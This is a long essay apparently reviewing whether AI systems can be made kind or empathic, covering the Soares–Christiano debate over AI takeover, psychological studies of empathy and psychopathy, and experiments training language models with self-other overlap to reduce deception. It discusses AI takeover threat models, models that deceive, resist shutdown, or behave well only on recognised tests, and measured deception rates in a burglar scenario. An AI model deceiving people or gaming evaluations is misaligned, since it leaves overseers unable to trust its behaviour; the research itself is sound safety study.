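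Pope suggested measuring the distance in bits of selection, each of which halves the field. If one person in $n$ is as kind as we would want an AI to be, picking out that person takes $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 10 for one person in a thousand and 30 for one in a billion. Pope thought it significant that so little selection could make such a large difference, though he granted that it may be hard to select for kindness itself and not something that resembles it. The calculation also starts from human beings, so it supports adapting a human design much more than it supports expecting kindness from a different design.

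Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidental features of human life that encouraged kindness. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, drew the opposite lesson from them. He answered that if ten separate things each made people a bit kinder, other minds would probably have a few such things too.

How common kindness is among possible minds depends on how the features that produce it combine. Suppose there are ten such features, and each has an independent, even chance of turning up in a given kind of mind. If any one of them is enough for a little kindness, 1,023 out of 1,024 kinds of mind will have some, but if all ten are required, only one will. Christiano thinks the features add up, while Yudkowsky's conclusion makes more sense if several have to occur together, but neither has shown how they combine.

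### Empathy may depend on shared machinery

You may wince when you see somebody drop a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this happens because our ancestors needed to predict one another and found it convenient to use their own brains as models. Pretending to be the other person would then have made them feel some of what they imagined that person feeling.

Soares's third proposition is that an AI needn't share this arrangement. It has no toes and no pain signals, so it has to learn about sore toes from the outside. Several separate parts of it might serve the functions that pain serves in us, in which case it would have no single feeling that thinking about a hurt human could trigger.

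He uses empathy as an example of how the same training could affect two kinds of mind differently. He doesn't claim that AIs will certainly lack it. If this theory of empathy is wrong, something else about human minds produces empathy, and an AI might lack that instead. The 2025 supplement compares this to robot arms. Someone who had seen only biological arms might expect a robot arm to need blood, but engineers build robot arms without it.

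This is a serious problem for anyone who expects empathy to appear by itself, but an engineer could treat it as a specification. The shard theory reviewer said that if empathy requires a mind to represent itself and others in the same way, designers have to build minds that do. The reviewer also expected developers to make similar choices anyway, because using one model for both self and others is an easy shortcut. Some researchers have since tried to increase self-other overlap in language models.

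Byrnes partly agrees with Soares here. One reason Byrnes doesn't want to copy human drives exactly is that empathy depends on human architecture.

### Machines that learn from human writing

Language models may be less alien than this proposition assumes, because they begin by learning to predict what people write. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that AI systems will probably occupy a small part of the range of possible minds, close to human ones. They learn from data similar to ours and, in his view, by fairly similar processes.

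Joe Carlsmith makes a more cautious argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of the 2025 book. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. A language model learns early what honesty and harmlessness mean, so later training can attach motives to those concepts. Understanding honesty doesn't make a system honest, but Carlsmith thinks it makes honesty more likely. He is also impressed by how well simple training on human feedback has worked, even in situations somewhat unlike those it covered.

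In his account of empathy, Soares suggests that people may have modelled others first, and that natural selection then reused the same machinery to model the self. A language model also learns about people before developers train it to act as an assistant, so its representation of itself may draw on its representations of people. This overlap wouldn't necessarily make a person's pain matter to the model.

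Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the general objection in *If AIs are trained on human data...*, another part of their supplement. They accept that human text makes human concepts more prominent in a model's thinking, but they expect little benefit from this. They compare it to monkeys at typewriters, which are vastly more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare but will still never produce either. They think a tangle of strange machinery drives today's models, and cite the way models seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic.

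The analogy to monkeys typing at random takes for granted how unlikely the right motives are, which is the point in dispute. Training, unlike random typing, repeatedly corrects a model. A contributor to the discussion of slightly nice AIs had a better argument for the pessimists. We can usually infer something about a person's motives from their kind behavior because we know how people work, but kind words from a language model may have a quite different cause.

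Carlsmith thinks the motives of today's systems may well be strange, but he doubts that they have to be human to be safe. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, and people still find them reliable enough to use. He wants AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people or seize power, and such systems wouldn't need to share our hopes for the future. If they can be built, designers don't need human kindness as a blueprint, and Soares's first three propositions matter much less. Carlsmith adds that relying on strange motives in machines smarter than people would still be extremely dangerous.

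### What an AI might discard on reflection

Even if a machine acquired some kindness, it might not keep it. Soares's fourth proposition concerns an AI that notices and resolves conflicts among its motives. It applies equally whether the kindness arose by itself or somebody engineered it.

Suppose an AI is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends ruthless moves when it thinks about strategy in the abstract. It could make its strategy kinder, or it could conclude that the strategy was right, remove the kindness and secure cooperation in other ways. Or suppose it is kind only to a smiling person in front of its camera. Once it notices this, it might extend the kindness to people it can't see, or dismiss the reaction as a quirk.

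We can't tell from a motive's strength whether it will survive reflection. Soares imagines a person who loves mocking the other side but has a faint doubt about it. After enough thought, the person stops because of that doubt. Most of us would welcome that change, but a machine might have a faint doubt about kindness and stop being kind in the same way.

Berg responds to attacks on human moral thinking by pointing out that people use their moral faculties to criticise those same faculties. Someone who realises that she pities only the victims she sees on television may start giving to victims she doesn't see, because she already cares about people. Reflection can therefore extend kindness as well as destroy it. The shard theory reviewer similarly expects an agent that values altruism, and approves of valuing it, to avoid changes that it can see would remove its altruism, but concedes that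 getting an agent to that stage is probably not easy.

An engineer would therefore have to make kindness influence both how the machine treats people and how it revises itself. Byrnes's Approval Reward might help, since an agent that takes pride in being kind has a reason to stay kind. But Byrnes still expressed "strong agreement" with Soares that things can go wrong when the machine revises itself.

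People have become far more capable over the centuries, yet most are still fairly nice to one another. Perhaps whatever kept us nice could keep machines nice too. One reply on *The curious case* is that our tools improved while our nature stayed the same. Nobody has yet been able to redesign their own mind, which is the step that worries Soares.

Another reply is that people have strayed a long way from what natural selection rewards. With a little effort, a man can father hundreds of children through sperm donation, but almost none try. Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that if an AI cared about goodness only as much as people care about spreading their genes, the future wouldn't be particularly good. This comparison puts AI designers in the place of natural selection, which rewarded spreading genes but produced people who care mostly about other things. Comparing people's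 earlier values with their later ones gives a more hopeful result, but it judges those changes by values we already hold.

Christiano found one related argument compelling. Natural selection shaped human motives while our ancestors were less intelligent, and it might have removed kindness if it had kept acting on smarter people. Developers do keep training AI as it gets smarter. He thinks this would eliminate kindness only if kindness were a handicap during training, so developers could at least try to avoid making it one.

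### Would slight kindness be enough?

In a long exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that AI systems might still care about people a little if they took control of the world. By kindness he means helping weak creatures that already exist to get what they want, and he sets a very low standard for it. People eat cows, but they also care slightly about what cows would prefer. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of weak creatures.

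He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 percent confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on humans. He asked why it would be a million times less kind than the one intelligent species we have observed. Developers train AI to imitate people and to appear kind, which seems at least as likely to produce kindness as the forces that shaped us. A preference that takes so few resources to satisfy would also face almost no selection pressure.

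A tiny share of an AI's resources could be enough to keep people alive. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI that captured all the rest could leave us ours and give up almost nothing. Christiano doesn't find this especially comforting. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent, and objected mainly to treating everyone's death as nearly certain.

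Caring a little doesn't always mean giving a little, however. Suppose an AI gives people a share $x$ of its resources, keeps the rest, and places a weight $k$ on what people receive. If every unit is worth as much to it as the one before, it maximises

$$(1-k)(1-x) + kx,$$

and it gives people nothing whenever $k$ is below one half. If additional units are worth less and less, it might instead maximise

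$$(1-k)\log(1-x) + k\log x.$$

The best choice is then $x = k$, so an agent that gives people a weight of one millionth would give them a millionth of everything. Christiano measures kindness mainly by the share an agent would give, which leaves open how likely a weak preference is to make it give anything. A contributor to the same discussion raised a similar difficulty, that people spend much more on eating animals than on protecting them.

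Soares mostly objected to the idea of satisfying people's preferences. An AI might grant every human wish within a small budget, and only the most careful people would survive their own wishes. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that enforces the values of the 2020s forever, and another that counts nematodes as people and builds a paradise for them. They also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with one another. A person who loves nature might still remove its most agonising parasites, and an AI fond of people might likewise change some things about them.

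Christiano thought this made ordinary consideration sound stranger than it is. If people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, most people would try something else. They could avoid killing the creatures without knowing exactly what they wanted. Soares moved a little towards his view, allowing at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an uncontrolled AI would keep people around and warp them, which would still be a bad outcome for people.

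Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, returned to the effects of reflection. He expects ideas such as "existing weak agents" to stop making sense to a mind as it learns more, much as people who stopped believing in sky gods stopped wondering what they owed them. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, took this to imply that people who thought long enough would favour human extinction, which he found implausible. Habryka's analogy also has a weakness, because sky gods turned out not to exist, whereas people would still exist even if we had a better theory of what they are.

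Competition could also eliminate kindness. If AIs keep building new AIs, those that devote no resources to people may outgrow the rest. One reply is that an AI with long-term aims can pursue power now and be kind later, so selection needn't remove its kindness. But if the competition itself made Earth uninhabitable, perhaps by boiling the oceans, protecting people might take more resources than a slightly kind AI was willing to give up.

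### What would count as evidence

If Soares is right, we should expect AI systems that train together to learn to cooperate with partners who can reward or punish them, and to neglect those who can't. We should also expect small changes in how developers build a system to make large differences to how it treats people, and kind behaviour to weaken when a system can examine and revise its own motives. If a deliberately engineered drive weakened in this way, that would count against Byrnes's plan as well as the more general hope.

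His opponents should expect differently built systems to develop similar concern for others, including those who can do nothing for them in return. They should also expect a system that discovers a gap in its kindness to tend to fill it. Tests of these predictions would be convincing only if the system didn't recognise them as tests, since a system that merely wanted to seem kind would pass any test it recognised.

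The two sides also disagree about how much the behaviour of today's systems can show about alignment. Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat a chatbot's bizarre behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Writing about the book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, make a similar charge in their essay's title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time needn't be 95 percent nice, and that its behaviour now is little evidence of what it would do with far more power. The warning is fair, but it also limits what they can conclude from bad behaviour.

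Carlsmith identifies something that would count in their favour. When he wrote, models that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly seemed to do so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task. He hadn't seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a truly alien goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

Byrnes describes a more demanding test for the engineering plan. He hopes for a science that could use a machine's innate drives and training environment to predict the motives it will develop. If researchers built a machine and it had the motives they had predicted, they would have a real answer to Soares's point about detail. If the motives kept surprising them, Soares could reasonably say they still didn't know which details mattered.

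## Whether empathy improves people's own decisions

Before designers decide which details of human empathy to copy, they need some evidence that empathy improves people's decisions. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) assume that it does in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*. They hold that moral decisions require empathy and that all machines are psychopaths by default. They imagine an AI that calculates that slower population growth would avert a likely extinction, so it releases a virus that will infect everyone and sterilise half of them. Most people would find this abhorrent. They may react this way out of empathy, or because they believe nobody should do such a thing to people without their consent. Experiments on people can separate such explanations a little better.

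### Helping when it is easy to leave

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent much of his career studying whether people ever help others for the others' sake. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), he argues that they do, and that the source is "empathic concern", an emotion felt for someone in need. Empathic concern is closer to compassion than to affective empathy, although people usually cite his experiments as evidence about empathy.

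The rival explanation is that people help to stop feeling bad themselves. *Why help others* quotes Darwin, who thought we relieve another's suffering partly to relieve our own painful feelings. Both motives lead to helping when the onlooker can't get away, but when leaving is easy, someone who only wants to feel better should leave.

Batson and his colleagues tested this in 1981 with 44 female students. As *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* recounts, each participant watched on a monitor as a young woman called Elaine appeared to receive electric shocks. Elaine turned out to be unusually sensitive to them, and the experimenters asked the participant to take her place. Some participants would have to go on watching if they refused, while others could leave. To vary how much concern the participants felt, the experimenters told some of them that Elaine's values and interests were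 very like their own and told others that they were very different. The percentages who agreed to take the shocks were:

| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |

When Elaine seemed different from them, most participants who could easily leave did so. An easy exit had no such effect when she seemed similar, as Batson's theory predicts. However, each group had only 11 women, so the 18 percent who stayed when Elaine seemed different were just two people.

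As Byrnes's spider example suggests, leaving the room doesn't stop someone thinking about Elaine, so a participant might have taken the shocks to spare herself a week of guilt. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) tested this by leading some participants to expect that they would soon forget the person in need. Those who felt concern still helped, even though forgetting would have ended their discomfort without their helping.

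Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1997) raised a different doubt, arguing that people help those with whom they feel a kind of oneness, and so are partly helping themselves. The Elaine experiment can't rule this out, because it produced concern for Elaine by making her seem similar to the participants. Whether people help out of concern or oneness hardly matters to Elaine, but it would matter a good deal to people who depended on a machine that had little in common with them.

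Later work with a different method supports Batson. In *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* (2015), participants could give up money to reduce a stranger's pain. Participants' general tendency to feel concern for others predicted how much they gave up, but their tendency to become distressed did not.

Batson never claimed that concern was the only source of altruism. In a reply to a reader on the National Humanities Center site, he accepts that much helping by children and other primates probably doesn't come from empathy. Berg had pointed to this helping as a sign of the core processes he wanted to copy, so those processes may differ from the mechanism Batson studied.

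### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Fewer than 350 living Americans a year donate a kidney to someone they don't know. *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* (2018) compared 25 of these donors with 27 similar people who had not donated. Researchers at Georgetown University scanned their brains while they felt painful pressure on a thumbnail and while they watched a stranger feel the same. The donors' responses to their own pain and to the stranger's overlapped more in the anterior insula, a region involved in pain and emotional awareness. The same was true of fear in the moments before the pain.

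O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019), in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, applied a stricter test to largely the same data. They trained a program to tell painful trials from painless ones using a person's brain activity while that person felt the pressure. They then ran it on the same person's brain activity while watching the stranger, and repeated the test in the other direction. The program's accuracy measured how alike the two patterns of activity were, and in several regions it was more accurate for the donors.

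Everyone also watched a second round after being told to imagine how the stranger felt. The groups then no longer differed in their response to pain, though they still differed in their response to fear. So most people could respond to pain, at least, as the donors did, but the donors did so without being asked. O'Connell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which similar instructions made psychopathic offenders' responses nearly indistinguishable from other people's. A designer who wanted to copy the donors' trait would therefore have to copy both the ability to empathize and the habit of using it.

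Researchers who train language models to increase self-other overlap cite the donor studies, which are weaker evidence than they may appear. The two papers share their data, so the second doesn't replicate the first. The scans took place after the donations, and nobody knows whether the overlap led people to donate. The donors rated the stranger's pain no higher than the controls did. If the brain measure is right, asking people how much they empathise will miss some of what matters.

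### What psychopathy takes away

If empathy keeps people decent, those who have little of it should tend to behave badly. Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes callousness, manipulation and impulsiveness. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) gives estimates of its prevalence of 1 to 4.5 percent among adults in general and 10 to 35 percent among prisoners. But because the traits occur together, we can't tell from a high crime rate among people with psychopathy how much their lack of empathy contributes to it.

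Three meta-analyses, which pool earlier studies, suggest which abilities psychopathy affects. Song and colleagues looked at theory of mind in 7,463 people. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (2025) covers affective empathy. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) examines moral judgment in 4,376 people. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, and squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

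| Psychopathic traits go with | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower affective empathy | −0.35 | 12% |
| Worse performance on theory-of-mind tasks | −0.13 | 1.6% |
| Atypical choices in moral dilemmas | 0.16 | 2.6% |
| Atypical moral reasoning | 0.10 | 1% |

Singer's statement that psychopathy leaves theory of mind intact is therefore nearly right, though the result also depends on how researchers measure theory of mind. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026), people with more psychopathic traits rated themselves worse at understanding others' feelings, but did about as well as anyone else on a task that tested this. Their affective empathy was lower on both kinds of measure. Among the 800 prisoners in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (2026), the highly psychopathic men reported less concern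 for others and less perspective taking. The difference in perspective taking was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for concern.

Psychologists use lack of empathy to diagnose psychopathy, so measures of the two partly overlap by definition. Given that overlap, the correlation of −0.35 between affective empathy and psychopathy is modest.

#### Do psychopaths judge wrongly, or not care?

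Marshall and colleagues discuss a 2010 study in which Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Cima's team concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Others hold that psychopaths lack real moral knowledge, and some have argued that the law should therefore hold them less responsible for their crimes.

The small correlations with moral judgment favour Cima's side, but they are hard to interpret because an "atypical" answer to the dilemmas usually means more willingness to kill one person to save five, which many philosophers consider correct. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews studies that vary the dilemmas to separate regard for consequences from regard for moral norms. People high in psychopathy consistently gave less weight to norms. In some samples they also gave less weight to consequences, so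 their answers did not simply reflect more concern for saving the five.

Another line of research asks people to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. In 1995 James Blair found that psychopathic prisoners did this badly. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later found that prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores didn't do worse. *Psychopaths and blame* objects that Aharoni's team had told the prisoners that half of the acts belonged in each category, which helped the more intelligent prisoners guess. Intelligence accounted for 54 percent of the variation in their answers, and the emotional traits of psychopathy did predict worse answers.

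The deficit may be specific to fear. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, report three studies in which psychopathy barely affected judgments about physically hurting people but impaired judgments about frightening them. Fear was also where the kidney donors still differed from other people after the instruction to empathise. The two findings fit together, but Abigail Marsh worked on both, and it would be good to see them replicated by laboratories that don't share her theory.

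Not caring seems to be a larger part of the problem than not knowing, but the two aren't entirely separate. Someone who is unmoved by other people's fear has less reason to learn what frightens them.

### Bloom's case against empathy

Paul Bloom, in *Against Empathy* (2016), doubts that a lack of empathy explains why psychopaths are violent. He cites a meta-analysis by David Vachon and colleagues (2014), which found a correlation of only −0.11 between empathy and aggression. Bloom uses "empathy" to mean affective empathy, which he compares to a spotlight that lights up only one or two people at a time and that we tend to point at people who are close, attractive or like us.

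Bloom gives the example of a little girl who becomes desperately ill from a bad batch of vaccine. If you meet her and her family, you will want to stop the vaccinations. Stopping them might cause a dozen other children to die, but you can't feel those children's pain because nobody can say which children they would be. Bloom thinks people should rely on what he calls rational compassion, which means wanting others to do well and then working out coolly how to bring that about.

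#### The girl on the waiting list

One of his best pieces of evidence comes from Batson, who was not trying to discredit empathy. In an experiment by Batson, Klein, Highberger and Shaw (1995), participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She was on a charity's waiting list for help that would make her remaining time more comfortable. Participants could move her up the list, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed the help more. Of those told to stay objective while they listened, 33 percent moved her up, compared with 73 percent of those told to imagine how she felt.

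In a companion experiment, people who favoured somebody out of empathy still agreed with everyone else that doing so was less fair and less moral. Batson and his colleagues concluded that altruism and justice are separate motives that sometimes conflict.

This result is awkward for Bloom as well as for empathy's admirers. Bloom recommends rational compassion, and the feeling that Batson's instructions produce is concern for Sheri, which is already compassion. If that concern made people unfair to the other children, replacing shared pain with compassion would not have helped those further down the list without the reasoning Bloom also recommends.

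#### One victim or many

The evidence that empathy does not respond to the number of people in need has weakened. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let people give part of a $5 payment to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who received both gave $1.43. Psychologists call this greater generosity towards a single known person the identifiable victim effect.

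A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) found that the effect was real but tiny, with a correlation of 0.05. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) then repeated the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Giving the same for one girl as for millions may be sensible, because a few dollars buy the same amount of food in either case, though defenders of Bloom could answer that people who do this are still ignoring the numbers. This evidence is too weak to support the vaccine example.

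#### Our side and theirs

Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) studied Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' to refugees and Greeks' to Germans. People who felt more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to see it harmed. Empathy for their own group had the opposite effect. So a general increase in empathy could leave hostility unchanged, or make it worse if most of the increase was for people's own group.

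Compassion can have this problem too. Simas, Clifford and Kirkland (2020) found that Americans who tended to feel more concern for others were more polarised in their feelings about the two political parties. Presumably, their concern is mostly for people on their own side.

The kidney donors show that this bias isn't fixed. The psychology writer Christian Jarrett quotes the 2018 study's researchers as saying that people ordinarily show such overlap only for those close to them. The donors showed it for strangers. But they are a very unusual group, and the researchers accept that their findings may not apply to anyone else.

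### Caring without sharing the pain

Distinguishing between kinds of empathy resolves some of the disagreement between Bloom and his critics. In *Friends or Foes*, Jean Decety and Jason Cowell (2014) ask whether empathy is necessary for moral behaviour. They recommend dropping the word "empathy" and asking about emotional sharing, empathic concern and perspective taking separately. In their view, sharing an emotion can lead someone to start caring, but it is not always necessary or helpful.

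It can also end in the empathic distress that Singer describes. *The neural mediators of kindness-based meditation* cites nearly two decades of research linking this distress, and the withdrawal that follows, to excessive overlap between self and other. A young child who sees another child crying may crawl into a parent's lap for comfort. Children help more as they develop a sense of themselves as separate people, and those who recognise themselves in a mirror are more likely to help later on. This complicates the lesson of the donor studies, because the donors had more overlap than other people and didn't withdraw. Perhaps they combined a strong response with a clear sense of whose pain it was, but the scans can't show whether they did.

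Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues (2014) tried to separate empathy from compassion through training. Women watched films of people suffering after several days of practice in empathy (sharing others' pain), and again after practice in compassion (cultivating warm wishes towards others). The empathy training made them feel worse and increased activity in the anterior insula and another region that responds to pain. After the compassion training, their distress fell back and their positive feelings increased, as did activity in regions associated with reward and affiliation. All the women learned empathy first, so the order may have contributed to these results. They also had no opportunity to help anyone, since they were only watching films.

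A larger project led by Singer did measure behaviour. Anne Böckler and colleagues (2018) report on volunteers who spent nine months practising attention, compassion and perspective taking in three-month blocks. Compassion training increased altruistic behaviour such as giving, but perspective-taking training did not. We would expect this difference if caring and understanding were separable in practice.

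Still, the evidence for such training justifies only moderate enthusiasm. Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018) pooled trials of meditation and found that compassion rose only when one of the trial's authors had taught the course or when the comparison group was on a waiting list. Volunteers who spend weeks learning to be compassionate also know what the researchers hope to find, which may affect how they respond.

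#### Concern without fluent mind-reading

Autism provides another kind of evidence, though it needs careful interpretation. Many autistic people find it hard to work out what non-autistic people are thinking, especially from faces and hints. The sociologist Damian Milton has pointed out that non-autistic people misread autistic people too. Difficulty understanding what other people are thinking does not imply a lack of concern for them.

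In 1996 Blair tested whether autistic children could distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, as he had earlier done with psychopathic prisoners. The children could, including those who failed standard tests of false belief. Alice Jones and colleagues (2010) compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what other people thought but cared less about hurting them, whereas the autistic boys had trouble working out what other people thought but did care about hurting them.

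These studies were small, the people in them varied widely, and sorting stories about hitting and about talking in class is a crude measure of morality. Still, the results count against the idea that an agent must be good at inferring what people think before it can take their welfare seriously. An agent that cares about people can ask them what they want instead of inferring it.

### The trait worth copying

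Among the traits in these studies, the evidence for improving people's decisions is strongest for compassion. Batson's participants helped Elaine out of concern when they could have left, and the limited evidence from training suggests that practising compassion makes people more generous. Shared distress gives an agent a reason to help but also a reason to look away, while theory of mind gives it no reason to help.

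Byrnes's Sympathy Reward falls between shared distress and compassion. Its penalty resembles the discomfort that people try to escape, but he expects it to teach the machine to care about its friends for their own sake. Researchers could test whether the training had produced distress or compassion with a version of the Elaine experiment, by giving the machine an easy way to stop noticing the suffering and seeing whether it still helped.

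But most of this evidence concerns how much people help, and a generous decision isn't necessarily safe. The people who moved Sheri up the list were compassionate, and they knew that other children would wait longer as a result. A machine that handled thousands of waiting lists would need something to make it apply its compassion equally to everyone. Universalization would do that in this case, because the list would soon stop working if everybody moved up the one child they had heard about.

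## Whether engineered empathy makes machines behave more safely

Researchers have tried to engineer something like empathy in several ways. Some have trained language models to represent other people more like the models represent themselves. Others have included a partner's payoffs in a simulated agent's objective. Still others have found patterns inside a model that correspond to emotions, then strengthened or weakened those patterns.

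These experiments variously measure empathic tone, empathic representation and safe choices. A model has an empathic tone if it tells a bereaved customer how sorry it is. It has an empathic representation if its internal activity responds to somebody else's state much as it responds to its own. It makes a safe choice if, for example, it leaves the customer's private files alone. Each can happen without the others. A model could express sympathy while misusing the customer's files, or leave them alone without showing any empathy.

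### Treating Bob like yourself

The kidney donors showed unusually strong self-other overlap when they watched a stranger in pain. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to increase this overlap and tested whether the models then deceived less. All five researchers worked at AE Studio. One of them, Cameron Berg, had proposed copying prosocial mental processes two years earlier.

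The training uses pairs of texts that differ only in whom they describe. In one, the model reads that it wants to steal some object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on to the next layer. Carauleanu and colleagues chose one layer, took the list that each text produced there, and measured how far apart the two lists were:

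$$L = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(a_k^{\text{self}} - a_k^{\text{other}}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists, and $a_k^{\text{self}}$ and $a_k^{\text{other}}$ are the numbers in position $k$. For two very short lists, (2, 5, 1) and (4, 5, 0), the distance is (4 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 1.7. Training changes the model slightly to reduce the distance, then repeats this with other objects and wordings. The formula does not measure honesty. The method takes little computing time, about 65 minutes on a single graphics processor to train three models five times each.

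The test puts the model in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another an expensive one, and only the model is told which is which. The model's goal, like Bob's, is to steal the expensive object, and Bob asks where it is. Carauleanu and colleagues counted an answer as deceptive if it sent Bob to the cheap object. They tested each trained model on 250 versions of the scenario, with objects and rooms that had not appeared in training.

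| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When told to be honest to Bob | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. All three models are now long outdated. Their general ability declined only slightly. On MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, the largest model's score fell from 8.96 to 8.5, and the smallest model's hardly changed.

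The training worked well on close variations of the original story, such as calling the burglar Oliver or having both characters "want" the object instead of planning to steal it. Results were less even on two new stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room. In these stories, the larger models deceived almost every time before training and in less than 7 percent of cases after it. The smallest model still deceived in nearly every treasure hunt and in 59 percent of the escape rooms.

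These figures come from the fuller version of the paper. In a workshop version, Carauleanu and colleagues report deception falling from 95.2 to 15.9 percent for the same 7-billion-parameter model. That version compared the model's output scores for possible next words instead of its internal activations, because this took less computing power. The pattern of transfer was also nearly reversed, with deception falling to 58 percent in the treasure hunt but staying at 95 percent in the escape room. At least with a small model, it is hard to predict where the training will carry over.

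#### A simpler explanation

The models may have become honest without acquiring anything like empathy. If a model's goal is to get a vase and it has to suggest a room to itself, it will name the room with the vase. A model that processes "Bob" the way it processes "yourself" will name the same room to Bob, and that answer is honest because Bob is looking for the vase too. If he were looking for the umbrella in the other room, the model would still send him to the vase.

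Real concern for Bob would require the model to notice that his wants differ from its own. Carauleanu and colleagues tested a related ability with a scenario in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. After training, the two smaller models were still always right and the largest was right 95 percent of the time, so the training hadn't merged Bob's beliefs with the model's. A version in which Bob wants the umbrella would show whether the training had merged their wants.

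The honesty prompt is also a weak comparison. Oddly, a plain request to be honest made no difference, perhaps because the models were more strongly affected by the instruction that they wanted to stop others stealing the object. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred honest answers would be a stricter comparison, because it might reduce deception just as much without any reference to self and other.

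It also isn't obvious that deceiving Bob is wrong, since he is a burglar and many people would mislead him without feeling guilty. A machine that never misleads anybody might be safer because its users could rely on what it says. But that is an argument for honesty, and the test doesn't show whether the machine cares what happens to anyone.

The measurements inside the models support the idea of overlap only loosely. The average distance between "self" and "other" across one type of layer fell by about a quarter in the smallest model and by nearly half in the largest. It didn't change in the middle-sized model, even though deception had dropped by 91 percentage points. Carauleanu and colleagues then looked at another type of layer and found a reduction there. That may well be the right type to measure, but the result is weaker evidence because they chose it after the planned measure showed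 no change.

*Artificial Empathy* (2026), partly inspired by this work, calls the method "primarily intuition-driven" and notes that it depends on finding the right representations of self and other inside the model. Carauleanu and colleagues accept that their scenarios were simple and want tests on models that conceal their intentions over long periods. Such tests would be closer to the danger that worries safety researchers, because a model that hides its aims is unlikely to reveal them in a simple scenario about a burglar.

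#### A machine that ignores its rival

In a second experiment, Carauleanu and colleagues applied the method to two simulated agents moving around a small space with a real goal and a decoy. Only the blue agent could tell which was which, so the red agent followed it. One version of the blue agent earned a reward when red was close to the decoy, and it learned to lead red there before going to the real goal.

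The researchers then trained this deceptive agent further, with the reward for deceiving still in place. They fed it the same situation twice, once with the red agent out of sight and once with the red agent in view, and penalised the difference between its activations in the two cases. A second penalty kept its movements close to what they had been, so that it wouldn't simply forget how to play:

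$$\text{Loss} = \text{MSE}(A_{\text{self}}, A_{\text{other}}) + \text{MSE}(v_{\text{current}}, v_{\text{baseline}})$$

MSE is again the average squared difference, $A$ stands for activations, and $v$ stands for velocity. After 10,000 rounds, the agent behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive.

But here "self" means that the blue agent is alone, and "other" means that the red agent is present. Making the two alike teaches the blue agent to act as if red weren't there. An agent that ignores its rival can't set a trap for it or come to its rescue. The kidney donors showed nearly the opposite pattern, since their brains responded strongly to a stranger's pain.

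The same doubt applies to another promising result. The amount of overlap distinguished deceptive agents from honest ones with 94 percent accuracy over 100 to 500 rounds, and perfectly over longer runs. Carauleanu and colleagues hope that such a measure would be hard to fake. But in this game, the honest agent goes straight to the goal regardless of who is watching, while the deceptive one has to adjust to its victim. A helpful agent that went back for a lost partner would also have to adjust to that partner, so it could look deceptive by this measure.

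### Whether a language model has a self to overlap with

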